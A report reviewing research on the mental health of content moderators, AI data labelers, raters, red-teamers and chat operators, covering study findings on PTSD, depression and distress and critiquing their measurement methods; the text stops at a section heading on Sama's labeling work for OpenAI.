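# Psychological risks of working with AI models: content moderators, raters, red-teamers and chatbot testers

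## The jobs, and how psychological harm at work is measured

Technology companies pay people to look at material that software cannot judge reliably. Some of these workers review what users post on social media. Others work on AI models, mostly the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They label the examples a model learns from, score its answers, attack it to find weaknesses, or talk to it as a customer would. A third group writes to customers of chat services under invented identities. The work can harm people by exposing them to violent or sexual material for hours a day, making them write in the voice of an abuser, or leaving them attached to a model or unsure what is human in a conversation and what is not. Psychologists know most about how disturbing material affects content moderators, but even that research is young.

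### Moderators and data labelers

A content moderator reviews flagged posts, pictures, recordings or videos and decides whether they may stay on the platform. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025), a psychological study of the occupation, counted as a moderator anyone who had done this for at least six hours a week over at least three months. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (Gonzalez and Matias, 2024) collected moderators' quotas, largely from press reports: 900 videos a day on one platform, with 15 seconds for each; a profile every 100 seconds on a dating app; and a ticket every 55 seconds on another social network. The last quota comes to about 520 decisions in an eight-hour shift without breaks.

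Platforms rarely employ moderators directly, according to OSHwiki, the online encyclopedia of the European Union's workplace safety agency. Most moderators work through an outsourcing firm or online labor marketplace that supplies workers to technology companies. There is no official headcount because labor statistics have no code for the occupation and the large platforms do not disclose their numbers. Estimates from case studies and press investigations range from several thousand to the low tens of thousands of moderators for each large platform.

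A data labeler tags text, images, audio or video so that a model can learn from it. Michael Geoffrey Asia did this work in Nairobi for the contractor Sama. In *The Quiet Cost of Emotional Labor*, Asia (2025) lists the targets he had to meet, including billable hours, average handling time and quality scores. The material can be anything, so the job title is a poor guide to what a worker sees. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) explains that people must sort and annotate thousands of examples before a model can learn to write an autopsy report. Koebler (2026) reports in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that Asia at one time spent eight hours a day annotating pornography frame by frame. Yet Gauthier and colleagues used data labelers and technical support staff as their comparison group, because those particular workers did not expect to handle much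 graphic content.

### Raters, and how their feedback trains a model

A rater scores or compares a model's answers. Much of this work is used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that rewards a model for answers people prefer. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the best one. Engineers use many such choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer a rater would pick. They then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The raters' preferences, including their sense of what is harmful, therefore shape the chatbot's answers even to questions no rater has seen.

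Raters now write standards for answers as well as comparing them. A program can check whether code runs but not whether a financial analysis or an advertisement is good, so AI companies pay professionals to describe what a good one looks like. In *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, a writer under the pseudonym Katya describes such a job at Mercor, which sells training data. Katya and several hundred others invented questions that a user might ask, wrote an ideal answer to each, and added detailed criteria for judging answers. One task took hours. Managers referred to the AI developer only as "the client." Mercor paused the project two days after Katya started and then canceled it. On her next contract, she scored conversations between a chatbot and real users, many of them apparently Malaysians and Vietnamese practicing English, for tone and for how well the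 chatbot followed instructions.

Other raters have minutes to finish each task. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), a blog post, quotes the Guardian's interview with a worker named Sawyer, who rates Google's AI products through the contractor GlobalLogic. Sawyer had dozens of tasks a day and ten minutes for each. Some tasks contained distressing material, though neither the job title nor the description had mentioned content moderation. Google does not publish the size of this workforce. A person who works with GlobalLogic's raters told The Nation (2025) that it might reach 12,000 people across seven to ten contractors.

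OpenAI has a similar arrangement. *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (Schwartz, 2026), relaying an investigation by the news site 404 Media, reports that the company has thousands of contractors and that several lost their jobs for letting AI do the work. Hundreds of contractors reportedly read real ChatGPT conversations (Constantin, 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*). These conversations can include sensitive personal information, according to leaked documents and prompts seen by Cox (2026, *Inside 'Project Lily'*). A rater may therefore read what a stranger has confided and have no way to reply.

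Pay varies widely. The advertisement that led Katya to Mercor offered at least $45 an hour. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, reports a median of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at the computer waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for this time. A union that campaigns on these conditions helped run the survey, so the percentages may not hold for the whole workforce.

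### Red-teamers, chatbot testers and chat operators

Red-teaming means trying to make a model produce harmful output so that the developer can fix the weakness. The red-teamer is given a model, and usually a type of harm to look for, and must write prompts that bring it out. Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *AURA*, describe this as simulating the actions of a bad actor. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) contrasts red-teaming with other content work because red-teamers must create harmful material as well as look at it. Some researchers call this kind of work interactional labor. Red-teamers may also do ordinary labeling, and some of those interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) had to label graphic or pornographic images for model training. Companies have used volunteers, crowdworkers and full-time staff for red-teaming.

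A chatbot tester talks to a model without attacking it and reports where it misunderstands, contradicts itself or strikes the wrong tone. The job title has no settled meaning, and descriptions of the working day lack detail. Katya's second contract was similar, except that the conversations were other people's. In practice, the jobs overlap. Of the 67 content workers Zhang and colleagues surveyed, 25 did at least two of moderation, labeling and red-teaming. More than three-quarters called themselves full-time employees, apparently a better position than the one OSHwiki describes. However, the researchers recruited through companies and did not record the employer, so some of these employees may well have worked for outsourcing firms.

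The chat operator's job is the best documented of the three, mostly by Asia, who took it up to supplement his pay from Sama and interviewed seven colleagues. The contractor, New Media Services, advertised for people to provide "interactive and creative communication" by instant message. Asia ran three to five false profiles at once, such as a student in California or a nurse, and took over conversations that other operators had begun. He read the history and continued in the same persona, often with sexual messages, so that the customer would not notice the change of operator. Operators could not refuse or skip a conversation. Each message of the required length earned $0.05. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) forbade Asia to discuss the job, so he could not tell his wife what he did at night. He came to suspect that some customers took him for an AI companion, or that his messages were training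 one, but the company never told him whether either was true.

### Why people have to look at the material

According to OSHwiki, software still could not sort posts on busy sites by itself in 2019. AI systems now make more than 90% of moderation decisions on Facebook and Instagram, but the number of human moderators is large and growing because the volume of posts and the demands of regulators are increasing. People handle the cases that depend on context, such as whether a threat is a joke or whether a video of a killing is propaganda or evidence. Their decisions become training data for the automatic systems.

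Training AI models also requires people to read disturbing material. To train a filter to recognize threats, people read and label examples. Chatbots learn to refuse dangerous requests partly from raters who read the requests along with several possible answers. According to *Locating Risk* (2025), as machines take over routine annotation, people increasingly receive the complex and sensitive tasks. A worker could therefore handle fewer items and find more of them disturbing.

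### The clinical terms

Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) is a psychiatric diagnosis. A person with PTSD has unwanted memories of a trauma, avoids reminders of it, feels persistent fear, guilt or low mood, and is constantly on edge, with poor sleep and irritability. Secondary traumatic stress has much the same symptoms but comes from exposure to other people's suffering, and it is not a separate diagnosis. Psychologists developed the idea for social workers and therapists.

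Burnout is exhaustion, mental distance from the job and a sense of achieving little, caused by chronic stress at work. The World Health Organization classes it as an occupational phenomenon, not an illness. Moral injury is lasting guilt or shame from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent what one believes is wrong. Research on moral injury has mainly studied soldiers and healthcare workers, and Zhang and colleagues extend the concept to AI content work by analogy.

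The fifth edition of the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM-5), which the American Psychiatric Association published in 2013, allows a diagnosis of PTSD after exposure to trauma through electronic media, television, movies or pictures if the exposure is part of the person's work. The diagnosis requires a qualifying event, known as Criterion A, that involves actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence, but the patient need not have been there. Gauthier and colleagues quote the clause relevant to moderators, "repeated or extreme exposure to aversive details of the traumatic event(s)," for which the manual gives the example of police officers who repeatedly encounter details of child abuse. The reasoning is that people learn fear by watching others suffer as well as by suffering themselves, although watching is generally less likely to cause lasting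 illness.

A PTSD diagnosis requires more than meeting Criterion A, and most people who experience a potentially traumatic event never develop the disorder. Gauthier and colleagues cite a figure of 4% for those who do. The criterion also fits some of the jobs better than others. A moderator who reviews recordings of real child abuse clearly meets it. Insults and consensual pornography do not obviously involve death, injury or sexual violence, and a torture scene invented by a model did not happen to anyone. A worker could become seriously depressed from such material without qualifying for a PTSD diagnosis.

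### Questionnaires and interviews

Researchers can look for illness with screening questionnaires or diagnostic interviews. In a screening questionnaire, workers rate their own symptoms and the researchers add up the points. The PHQ-9, a common test for depression, has nine questions worth up to three points each, and Gauthier and colleagues treated a total of 10 or more as a probable diagnosis. In a diagnostic interview, a trained evaluator asks about each symptom, when it began, what it relates to and how far it disrupts the person's life, then judges whether the person's symptoms meet the full definition of the disorder. Gauthier and colleagues used only questionnaires with 166 moderators working for international contractors, but used both questionnaires and interviews in an American study of 45 people.

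The difference matters because even a decent questionnaire wrongly flags many healthy people when most of those tested are well. Suppose that 10 of a firm's 100 workers are ill, and that the test has a sensitivity of 80% (it flags 80% of people who are ill) and a specificity of 80% (it clears 80% of people who are well). It would flag 8 of the 10 ill workers and 18 of the 90 healthy ones, for a total of 26. A headline saying that a quarter of the staff has the disorder would more than double the true figure of 10%.

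If *x* in every 100 workers are ill, this test flags 0.8*x* + 0.2(100 − *x*), or 20 + 0.6*x*. It would therefore show 20 probable cases per 100 workers even if everyone were healthy. The error shrinks as illness becomes more common and disappears when 50 in 100 are ill. Above that level, the test misses more people than it wrongly flags. The test also makes differences between groups look smaller. If 10 in 100 workers are ill at one firm and 40 in 100 at another, it flags 26 and 44, so a real gap of 30 looks like 18. Real questionnaires have their own error rates, but the same pattern applies to them, including those used to estimate the share of moderators, often a quarter or more, who score above a cut-off for PTSD.

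Interviews need clinicians, who are scarce in many of the countries where moderators work. Gonzalez and Matias report 0.2 mental health professionals per 100,000 people in Kenya and 0.4 in India. Questionnaires are cheap and anonymous, which probably explains much of their popularity.

### Why the results are hard to compare

Gonzalez and Matias asked which questionnaires would suit this workforce. They searched the literature in May 2024, found 1,673 distinct publications, and read in full the 143 that tested whether a scale works in a related occupation such as nursing or social work. From these they chose 12 measures worth considering for people who review content. Their paper is a preprint, and a single coder classified the studies, but their central complaint, that the trauma and burnout scales come from professions with clients, is easy to check against the questions themselves.

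One burnout item, for example, concerns patients or clients who hold the respondent responsible for their problems. The 17-item Secondary Traumatic Stress Scale is based on the assumption that workers can choose their cases. Moderators have no clients, seldom choose what they review, and cannot help a child they see in a video. The Vicarious Trauma Scale has a less obvious problem, because half of its eight items concern the nature of the work, including how distressing the material is. A moderator with a heavy load will score higher for that reason alone, so researchers cannot use the total score to find out whether a heavy load causes trauma.

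Measuring harm across languages is also difficult. The most studied scale, the Maslach Burnout Inventory, had 76 validation papers in 23 languages, but a recent meta-analysis left its validity across cultures unclear. The Secondary Traumatic Stress Scale had 12 papers in three languages. Gonzalez and Matias therefore advise against ranking contractors in different countries by their burnout scores. They also warn that workers who fear stigma or trouble with an employer may avoid a diagnosis, which would bias results downward, whereas false positives in screening bias them upward.

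Researchers describe even the same result in different ways. A 2024 survey by Spence and colleagues found that just over half of the moderators surveyed scored above the cut-off on the CORE-10, a ten-item questionnaire. Gonzalez and Matias report this as an indication of clinical depression, while Gauthier and colleagues call it a clinical level of general distress. The second, more cautious description is correct because the CORE-10 measures general distress. The figure is therefore not comparable with a result from the PHQ-9, which measures depression.

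The fit is even worse for red-teamers and chat operators. Gonzalez and Matias define content review as classifying material without being able to intervene or interact, but red-teamers interact with a model all day, and chat operators with lonely customers. Scales built for therapists allow for a relationship with another person, but only one in which the worker is trying to help.

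## What reviewing disturbing material does to content moderators

Some moderators who watch recordings of assaults develop the symptoms of people who were attacked, even though they were never in physical danger themselves. Psychologists explain this by how people learn fear. After a car crash, a driver may feel frightened at similar intersections because the brain has linked the place with the injury. People also form such links by watching. Gauthier and colleagues give the example of someone who sees a serious accident on television and then avoids the badly designed intersection where it happened. This helps people avoid dangers they have not experienced. But a moderator may see hundreds of disturbing scenes a week, and many of the cues in them, such as a crying child, are part of ordinary life.

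### From image to symptom

For *The Psychological Impacts of Content Moderation on Content Moderators* (2023), Spence, Bifulco and colleagues interviewed 11 moderators from eight countries who had reviewed child sexual abuse material. The moderators had unwanted mental images of what they had seen at work. Sex with a partner was a common trigger, and some had to stop or deliberately think of something else. Being around children was another trigger, and a couple of moderators avoided them, especially when a child might become upset.

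Hate speech can have a similar effect. Spence and colleagues quote from an earlier study by Jereza, in which a moderator began scanning the tattoos of white men on the street for hate symbols, and hated doing it.

The 166 international moderators in Gauthier and colleagues' study had an average of 13 work-related intrusive memories in two weeks, although the number varied enormously. On average, they rated the distress of their worst memory at 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 7. Moderators with a more distressing worst memory had more severe PTSD and depression, but the number of memories had no detectable link to the severity of either. This fits a common clinical view that nearly everyone has unwanted memories after a shock, and that people become ill when the memories remain distressing.

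Avoidance helps to preserve that power, because a moderator who stays away from children feels relief but doesn't learn again that most children are safe. At work, avoidance is often detachment. One moderator Spence and colleagues interviewed treated the material like a television series. Most learned to shut down emotionally within a few months, which let them do the job, but a couple wondered whether being able to do it meant something was wrong with them.

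Moderators' beliefs change as well. Several came to distrust people in general, and a couple of women began to suspect that men they met might watch or commit abuse. "I just see the world a little bit less colourful," one moderator said. Spence and colleagues worry more about this slow change than about the intrusive images, because moderators may not notice it and it may outlast the job.

The work also affects moderators' sleep and family life. One moderator slept two or three hours a night for a week because they were afraid of falling asleep. Many moderators told relatives little or nothing about the work, partly to protect them, and then had to act cheerful at home after a bad day. Some of their colleagues quit when they planned to have children.

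The evidence on alcohol is less consistent. *Content moderator coping strategies*, an analysis of a survey by the same research group, found that about a fifth of moderators drank more than before they took the job. Those moderators had more distress and trauma symptoms than the rest, but drinking in itself was not linked to either. But in Gauthier and colleagues' American sample, 10 of 26 data labelers and support staff drank at hazardous levels, compared with 2 of 19 moderators.

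The 11 interviews show what these problems are like but not how common they are. The interviewers did not test for any disorder, and the researchers sorted the answers into PTSD symptom groups afterward. Some moderators seemed to be coping well. Several said at first that the job had not affected them and gave examples of its effects only when the interviewer pressed. They may have played down the harm at first, or the questioning may have led them to find some.

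Evidence from moderators only partly supports the theory of learned fear, which predicts that people with more empathy or more vivid mental imagery will suffer most. Gauthier and colleagues measured both traits and found that vivid imagery was associated with more severe PTSD in the international sample but not in the American one. Empathy did not predict PTSD in either sample.

### What questionnaires and clinical interviews found

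Gauthier and colleagues recruited their international sample by emailing staff at contractors for a major technology company, mainly in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. The average moderator was 28, worked 33 hours a week and spent three hours a day on potentially distressing material. Two-thirds had reviewed physical or sexual abuse of children. Microsoft paid for the research but had no part in its design or analysis.

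On the questionnaires, 25.9% of the 166 moderators scored above the cut-off for probable PTSD and 48.5% scored above the cut-off for probable depression. More than two-thirds had moderate or severe physical complaints, such as headaches and stomach trouble. Average PTSD and depression scores were below the cut-offs, so many moderators had few symptoms and a large minority had many.

In the whole sample, 25.9% were likely to have PTSD. The paper describes the share as about half, but that figure, 47.8%, covers only the 90 people who reported a qualifying trauma. The questionnaire asked about trauma at any time in life, so some of these cases may be unrelated to moderation.

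The American study was much smaller but used better methods. It compared 19 moderators in the Seattle area with 26 data labelers and technical support workers of similar age, income and education. Trained interviewers, supervised by clinical psychologists, assessed everyone twice, three months apart. Most of the moderators earned at least $90,000 a year, whereas nearly four-fifths of the international sample earned $30,000 or less.

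The questionnaires indicated more PTSD and depression than the interviews did. By questionnaire, 5 of the 19 moderators had probable PTSD, about the same proportion as in the international sample. The interviewers found current PTSD in only one moderator and in none of the comparison workers. Eight moderators screened positive for depression on the questionnaire, while the interviewers found a current mood disorder in 3. False positives, which any screening test produces, probably explain part of the gap. Nobody interviewed the international moderators, so it is unknown how many of them would have received a diagnosis.

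The comparison group of labelers and customer support staff also scored high on the questionnaires, with 31% having probable depression and 15% probable PTSD. Neither rate differed significantly from the moderators' 42% and 26%. Gauthier and colleagues compare their results with surveys of the general population, in which between 2% and 10% of people had depression in the past year. The labelers and support staff are a better comparison, and the moderators' excess over them looks much smaller. Even this comparison may not be ideal, since customer support is a stressful job.

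The most striking difference was in interviewer-rated PTSD severity, with a *d* of 1.50, meaning that the two groups' averages were 1.5 standard deviations apart. Researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. However, the moderators averaged only 5.6 points out of 80, and the comparison workers 0.04. The interviewers rated symptoms only in people with a qualifying trauma. All 19 moderators had one through their work, but only one comparison worker did. The other 25 comparison workers therefore all scored zero, which made the standard deviation small and *d* large. The result is good evidence that moderators commonly have some trauma symptoms from their work, but those symptoms were mostly mild.

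The finding that moderators were eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder also depends on the same three people. No comparison worker had such a disorder, so the ratio can't be calculated without a statistical adjustment. Gauthier and colleagues report a *p*-value of 0.04. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small numbers better, gives about 0.07 for the same counts, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. More moderators than comparison workers had experienced major depression at some point in their lives (11 of 19, compared with 7 of 26), but that could have happened before they took the job.

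After three months, the moderators still had more severe PTSD symptoms (*d* = 1.21), and again one of them met the criteria for a diagnosis. The groups no longer differed in depression or physical complaints.

Gauthier and colleagues found that by far the strongest predictor of moderators' PTSD and depression symptoms was how often they had thoughts such as "I'm a loser" or "My future is bleak." In the international sample, a rise of one standard deviation in these thoughts went with a rise of 0.67 standard deviations in PTSD severity and 0.74 in depression. Current stress also went with worse symptoms, as did avoidant coping, which includes denial, giving up and using alcohol or drugs to forget. People who described their workplace as less concerned with wellness had worse depression but not worse PTSD. The number of hours moderators spent on distressing material each day did not predict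 either condition.

### Surveys of distress in several countries

Three other surveys used the CORE-10, which measures general distress over the past week on a scale up to 40. For the first, *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing* (2024), Spence and colleagues recruited participants through professional networks and social media and asked them to pass the survey on. Nearly half were in Europe, and the average participant had moderated for more than four years.

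Later papers report the size and results of this survey in different ways. In all, 213 moderators started it, 188 completed the distress questionnaire and 167 reached the end. Papers that give the sample as 167 therefore understate the number behind the distress figures. The rates also vary, because each comes from a different threshold:

- 53% scored above 11 points, the level that separates people in need of treatment from the general public;
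- 47.6% scored 13 or more, which suggests depression;
- 34.6% had moderate or worse distress.

Only 6.9% were in the healthy range.

Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, repeated the survey at a single company that moderates for the entertainment industry. The first survey had an unknown response rate, which was a serious weakness, but here 160 of about 200 moderators answered. They were younger than the first survey's respondents, mostly men, and worked mainly in Asia and North America. Their distress was also lower, with 24.4% at the moderate level or worse and 33.8% at 13 points or more.

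The drop may mean that distressed moderators were more likely to answer the open survey, that this was a better employer, or that people are more guarded when their company hands out the questionnaire. The company approved the manuscript before publication. Unexpectedly, half of the 89 moderators who had moved from customer support said their wellbeing had improved.

### Moderators in Africa

*Beyond Content Exposure* (Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the worst results. The researchers surveyed 134 people from 12 African countries who had moderated content through contractors, mostly for Meta or TikTok, and interviewed 15 of them. The research team included former moderators, one of them a clinical psychologist, and recruited participants through moderators' own online groups. The average CORE-10 score was 21.9, about twice the 10.7 that Spence and DeMarco found.

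| Survey | Who answered | Exposure to distressing material | High distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing* | 188 moderators, nearly half in Europe | 41% daily | 34.6% moderate or worse |
| Spence and DeMarco | 160 moderators at one company | 29% daily | 24.4% moderate or worse |
| Abdelkadir and colleagues | 134 moderators in Africa, 62% of them former | 66% several times a day | 55% moderate-to-severe or severe |

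The percentages in the last column are not directly comparable because Abdelkadir and colleagues counted only people who scored at least 20 points, whereas the other surveys also included those with moderate distress. The difference would be even larger if all the surveys used the same cutoff.

Much of the apparent regional gap may come from heavier exposure and from the large number of former moderators. Most of the African participants had left the job, and most of the sample had seen distressing material several times a day. Current TikTok moderators in Africa averaged 17.2 points, close to the 16.9 averaged by moderators at Spence and DeMarco's company who saw distressing material daily, although the comparison is rough.

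Former moderators were more distressed than current ones. Abdelkadir and colleagues found this in a statistical model of all 134 participants, but they compared the two groups directly only among TikTok moderators, because their sample included no current Meta moderators. The 34 former TikTok moderators averaged 21.1 points, about four more than the 44 current ones, and 47% of them had moderate-to-severe or severe distress, compared with 32% of the current ones. Among former Meta moderators, the rate was 78%. The paper also gives 47% as the rate for all TikTok moderators, but its own counts come to 38%.

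Unemployment may explain some of this. Former moderators who had found other work scored about four points lower than those who had not, after the researchers adjusted for exposure, platform and length of service. Interviewees said other African employers place little value on moderation experience. One who had joined a lawsuit said moderation companies had blacklisted him.

The interviews give the fullest account of how working conditions add to the strain. Many moderators had moved abroad for jobs advertised as customer service or translation. Their contractors brought them in on short work permits that expired while the longer ones were still pending. One man said he felt afraid whenever he saw a police officer, because officers who stopped him wanted either his identity card or money. Without a valid permit, moderators could not take the annual trip home that their contracts promised.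 One interviewee linked a Nigerian colleague's suicide to her inability to return to her family.

Moderators were paid too little to afford a therapist of their own. To meet his targets, one moderator who had finished his queue had to keep opening and refreshing an empty queue, because the system recorded how much of his time he spent using it. Managers blocked YouTube, so moderators could not use it to watch football or listen to music during breaks. Their non-disclosure agreements also barred them from discussing the work with friends or family.

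The contractors' counselors were the remaining source of support, but every interviewee found the wellness programs unhelpful. Moderators believed that counselors told managers what they heard, and some said that managers had punished people for what they had shared. One counselor asked a moderator to imagine the worst image again. Another interviewee calculated that two therapists could see 42 people a day, while more than 200 people worked the shift. When counselors recommended changes, management ignored their recommendations.

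These accounts are detailed and consistent across two platforms and several contractors. They do not show how much of the distress comes from permits, pay, targets or poor counseling, because the statistical analysis did not include these factors. The researchers also chose interviewees partly for how detailed their survey answers were, which probably favored people with a lot to report.

### The Kenyan diagnoses

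Ian Kanyanya, a psychiatrist who heads mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, assessed people who had moderated Facebook in Kenya for Sama between 2019 and 2023. *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* (Stockwell, 2024) reports that 144 of the 185 people suing Meta and Sama volunteered for assessment, and that Kanyanya classed 81% of those assessed as having severe PTSD. One moderator had frequent nightmares, flashbacks and paranoia. Another became afraid of dotted patterns after seeing maggots crawl out of a decomposing hand.

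The diagnoses are important because a specialist made them, so they do not depend on questionnaire cut-offs alone. They also show that the illness, whatever its cause, persisted after people left the job. Kanyanya's affidavit, quoted in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *PTSD, depression and anxiety*, says that many were "still in a precarious emotional state" about a year after they stopped moderating.

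The 81% figure is weak evidence about moderators in general. People who believe that a job has made them ill are more likely to sue, and those with the worst symptoms may be more likely to volunteer for an examination. Even if all 41 claimants who did not volunteer were well, about 63% of the claimants would have severe PTSD. But the claimants were only part of the workforce, and Sama's Nairobi hub still had 260 moderators when it closed in 2023.

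The lawsuit also affects the assessments. The claimants knew that a diagnosis would help their case, and their own lawyers filed the reports. The assessments lacked the usual safeguards, such as a comparison group or a second examiner who did not know which side a person was on. This does not mean that anyone exaggerated. The claimants had also been through mass redundancy and a bitter dispute with their employer. That could have worsened their condition, although losing a job does not meet the definition of trauma for PTSD.

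Foxglove, a British organization that supports the claimants, says the work traumatized all of the hundreds of moderators tested, but the published figures do not support a claim that broad. The results of Abdelkadir and colleagues are consistent with Kanyanya's but may not be independent evidence. They studied former Meta moderators from Sama and one other contractor, some of whom may be among the claimants.

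### Does the amount of material matter?

Employers can limit how much disturbing material moderators see, or they can try to improve the conditions around the work. Which would help more depends partly on whether greater exposure does more harm, and findings on this are mixed. In the 2024 survey, moderators who saw distressing content daily had more distress and more trauma symptoms than those who saw it less than monthly. Spence and DeMarco found the same at their company. Gauthier and colleagues found no clear effect of hours and concluded that the workplace and people's responses to the work often matter more.

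Spence and colleagues asked how often moderators saw something distressing, and the answers ranged from never to daily. Gauthier and colleagues asked how many hours a day moderators spent on distressing material. Everyone in their international sample moderated regularly, and the most common answer was two hours. Spence and colleagues could therefore compare people who rarely see such material with people who see it all the time, while Gauthier and colleagues were mostly comparing people who see a lot of it with people who see somewhat more.

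Both results can therefore be true. At Spence and DeMarco's company, average distress was 12.3 points among moderators exposed to distressing material less than monthly, 12.7 among those exposed weekly or monthly, and 16.9 among those exposed daily. Spence and DeMarco call this a dose-response effect, but it looks more like a step than a steady rise. If harm rises sharply once exposure becomes daily and then levels off, a study of people who are all exposed daily will find little link between exposure and distress.

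Gauthier and colleagues' study leaves open whether longer daily exposure is harmful. Their best estimate for the international sample was that each extra hour a day added 0.64 points to the PTSD score (95% confidence interval −0.64 to 1.91). Four extra hours could therefore make no difference or add more than seven points, on a questionnaire with a cut-off of 27.5. The researchers acknowledge that employers' limits on daily exposure may have hidden a relationship, and that a stronger one could appear at longer hours.

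That explanation works less well for their American sample, where the analysis included labelers and support staff who spent far less time on such material. Hours did not predict symptoms there either, but the sample was tiny. Both analyses also had another problem. Gauthier and colleagues put hours into the same statistical model as the number of intrusive memories and the distress they caused. If graphic material makes people ill by leaving them with distressing memories, two moderators with equally distressing memories would be about equally ill, whatever their hours. Because the model compares people with similar memories, it would show little effect of hours even if long hours had caused those memories.

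The 2024 survey has a similar problem. After adjustment for age, sex, location and time in the job, moderators exposed daily scored 3.35 points higher for distress than those exposed less than monthly. Spence and colleagues then added three questions to the model: whether moderators talked to colleagues about distressing things, whether they got feedback on how their work helped users, and whether they felt bad about taking breaks. The gap fell to 1.07 points and was no longer statistically significant. Answers to the three questions explained about 23% of the variation in distress, compared with less than 3% for exposure.

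Spence and colleagues conclude that supportive colleagues and feedback weaken the effect of exposure, but they did not report the test this requires, which is whether exposure does less harm to moderators with good support than to those without it. Moderators with daily exposure may simply have worse working conditions. Guilt about breaks is also hard to interpret because, as they point out, it may be a symptom of distress. Spence and DeMarco repeated only the simpler comparison, without the three workplace questions, so the workplace findings still rest on one survey.

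Gauthier and colleagues' strongest predictor, negative thoughts, has the same weakness. Thoughts such as "I'm a loser" are part of depression, and the PHQ-9 includes a question about feeling like a failure, so a strong correlation between the two is almost inevitable. Negative thoughts at the first interview also predicted symptoms three months later, but the model did not adjust for how ill people already were at the first interview. People who are depressed in March are likely to have gloomy thoughts then and to be depressed in June, whether or not the thoughts cause anything. The PTSD result also came from only about 24 people.

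The evidence on workplace culture is weaker than the paper's conclusions suggest. Culture was associated with depression in both samples when the two were measured at the same time, but none of the workplace measures predicted PTSD or depression three months later. Participants also rated their own workplaces, and depression can make people see their workplace more negatively.

Abdelkadir and colleagues provide the best indication that both sides are partly right. In their model, each step up a seven-point scale of exposure frequency added 0.9 points of distress, or about 5 points between the lowest and highest steps. Still working as a moderator and having found another job each made a difference of about 4 points. Three surveys with different samples have now found distress roughly 3 to 5 points higher among the most frequently exposed, which is reasonable evidence that frequent exposure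 matters. It is still unknown whether the fourth hour of exposure in a day does more harm than the second.

### Who answers, who stays and who was already ill

All of these comparisons could be misleading if the people compared differ in other ways. Moderators who cannot bear the work tend to leave, and one of the 11 moderators Spence and colleagues interviewed in 2022 said turnover was highest on the teams with the most traumatic material. Surveys of current staff therefore miss the people the work harmed most, and those still reviewing the worst material may be unusually resilient. This would make both exposure and long service look safer than they are, and could explain why the 2024 survey found no more distress among moderators with many years in the job.

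Selection can also exaggerate the harm. Moderators who feel damaged have more reason to answer a survey about mental health or to join a group of former colleagues. Distress may also change how people report their exposure, because someone who is already anxious is more likely to count a given video as distressing. In Abdelkadir and colleagues' comparison of former and current moderators, the former workers may be worse off because the harm lasts, because the most distressed people left, or because those who recovered had lost touch with the online groups where the researchers recruited.

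Gauthier and colleagues, Spence and DeMarco, and Abdelkadir and colleagues all studied people who had already started the job, so some moderators may have been depressed beforehand. People with few other options may also be more likely both to take such work and to be under stress. Gauthier and colleagues say that their results do not prove that moderation causes mental illness. They call for studies that follow workers from their first days in the job until after they leave, and for trials that test the effects of changing the hours or conditions.

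## Disturbing prompts and outputs in AI training and rating work

People who train AI models handle much of the same material as content moderators, but researchers have studied the effects on them far less. Most of the evidence comes from journalists' interviews and from reports by labor and human rights organizations. These sources describe working conditions well but are poor evidence of how many workers become ill.

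### How harmful material reaches the people who train models

Some of the material serves as labeled examples for safety filters, which are separate models that check text for content such as hate speech and sexual violence before it reaches a user. In *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, Perrigo (2023) describes how OpenAI built such a filter for ChatGPT using text that seemed to come from the worst parts of the internet. Developers can also use the filter to remove toxic passages from the training data of later models.

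Other material goes into training so that the model can learn to recognize it. Ephantus Kanyugi of the Data Labelers Association in Nairobi told the news agency AFP, in the article published by Dawn, that labelers preparing crime scene images zoom in on dead people's wounds and trace the outlines. They have to keep looking at a wound while they trace it, whereas a moderator can move on after recognizing a corpse and making a decision.

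Raters also see what users type, say or upload, and people may ask a chatbot for things they would never post in public. The model's answers can be just as unpleasant. A rater who compares four answers to a request for a torture scene may have to read four slightly different versions of the scene and decide which is best.

In some tasks, workers must raise the disturbing subject themselves. People suing the data-labeling company Scale AI in the United States said they had to talk to a chatbot about topics such as how to poison or murder someone. Scale AI told AFP that it always warns workers about sensitive topics and lets them stop a task at any time.

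### How the work differs from social media moderation

Moderators often review recordings of real events, while raters may read a model's account of a fictional murder or look at an AI-generated image of abuse. Knowing that nobody was hurt might make this material easier to bear, but that is a guess. Raters cannot always tell whether a realistic image is synthetic, and even a synthetic image can have a real victim, because some "nudify" apps alter photographs of real people.

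Text also takes longer to judge than many images. Labelers at Sama, the Nairobi contractor, told Perrigo that they had to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, or one every two to four minutes. Sama put the number at 70, or about one every eight minutes. Moderators on one social network, by contrast, had 55 seconds per ticket. The labelers also could not safely skim. One had to classify an explicit story that began with a rape and later left the character's consent unclear. She asked OpenAI whether the story counted as sexual violence, and the documents Perrigo saw contain no reply.

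A moderator assigned to graphic violence knows roughly what to expect, but a rater may go from a question about grammar to one about suicide. Some raters, like Sawyer at GlobalLogic, took the job without knowing that it involved disturbing material. Raters may still see less of it overall than moderators do, because most rating tasks are probably harmless. At the one company Spence and DeMarco studied, distress was clearly higher only among moderators exposed every day. This might suggest that an occasional disturbing task does little lasting harm, but those moderators knew what their job involved, and such material may be worse for someone who isn't expecting it.

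### Sama's labeling work for OpenAI

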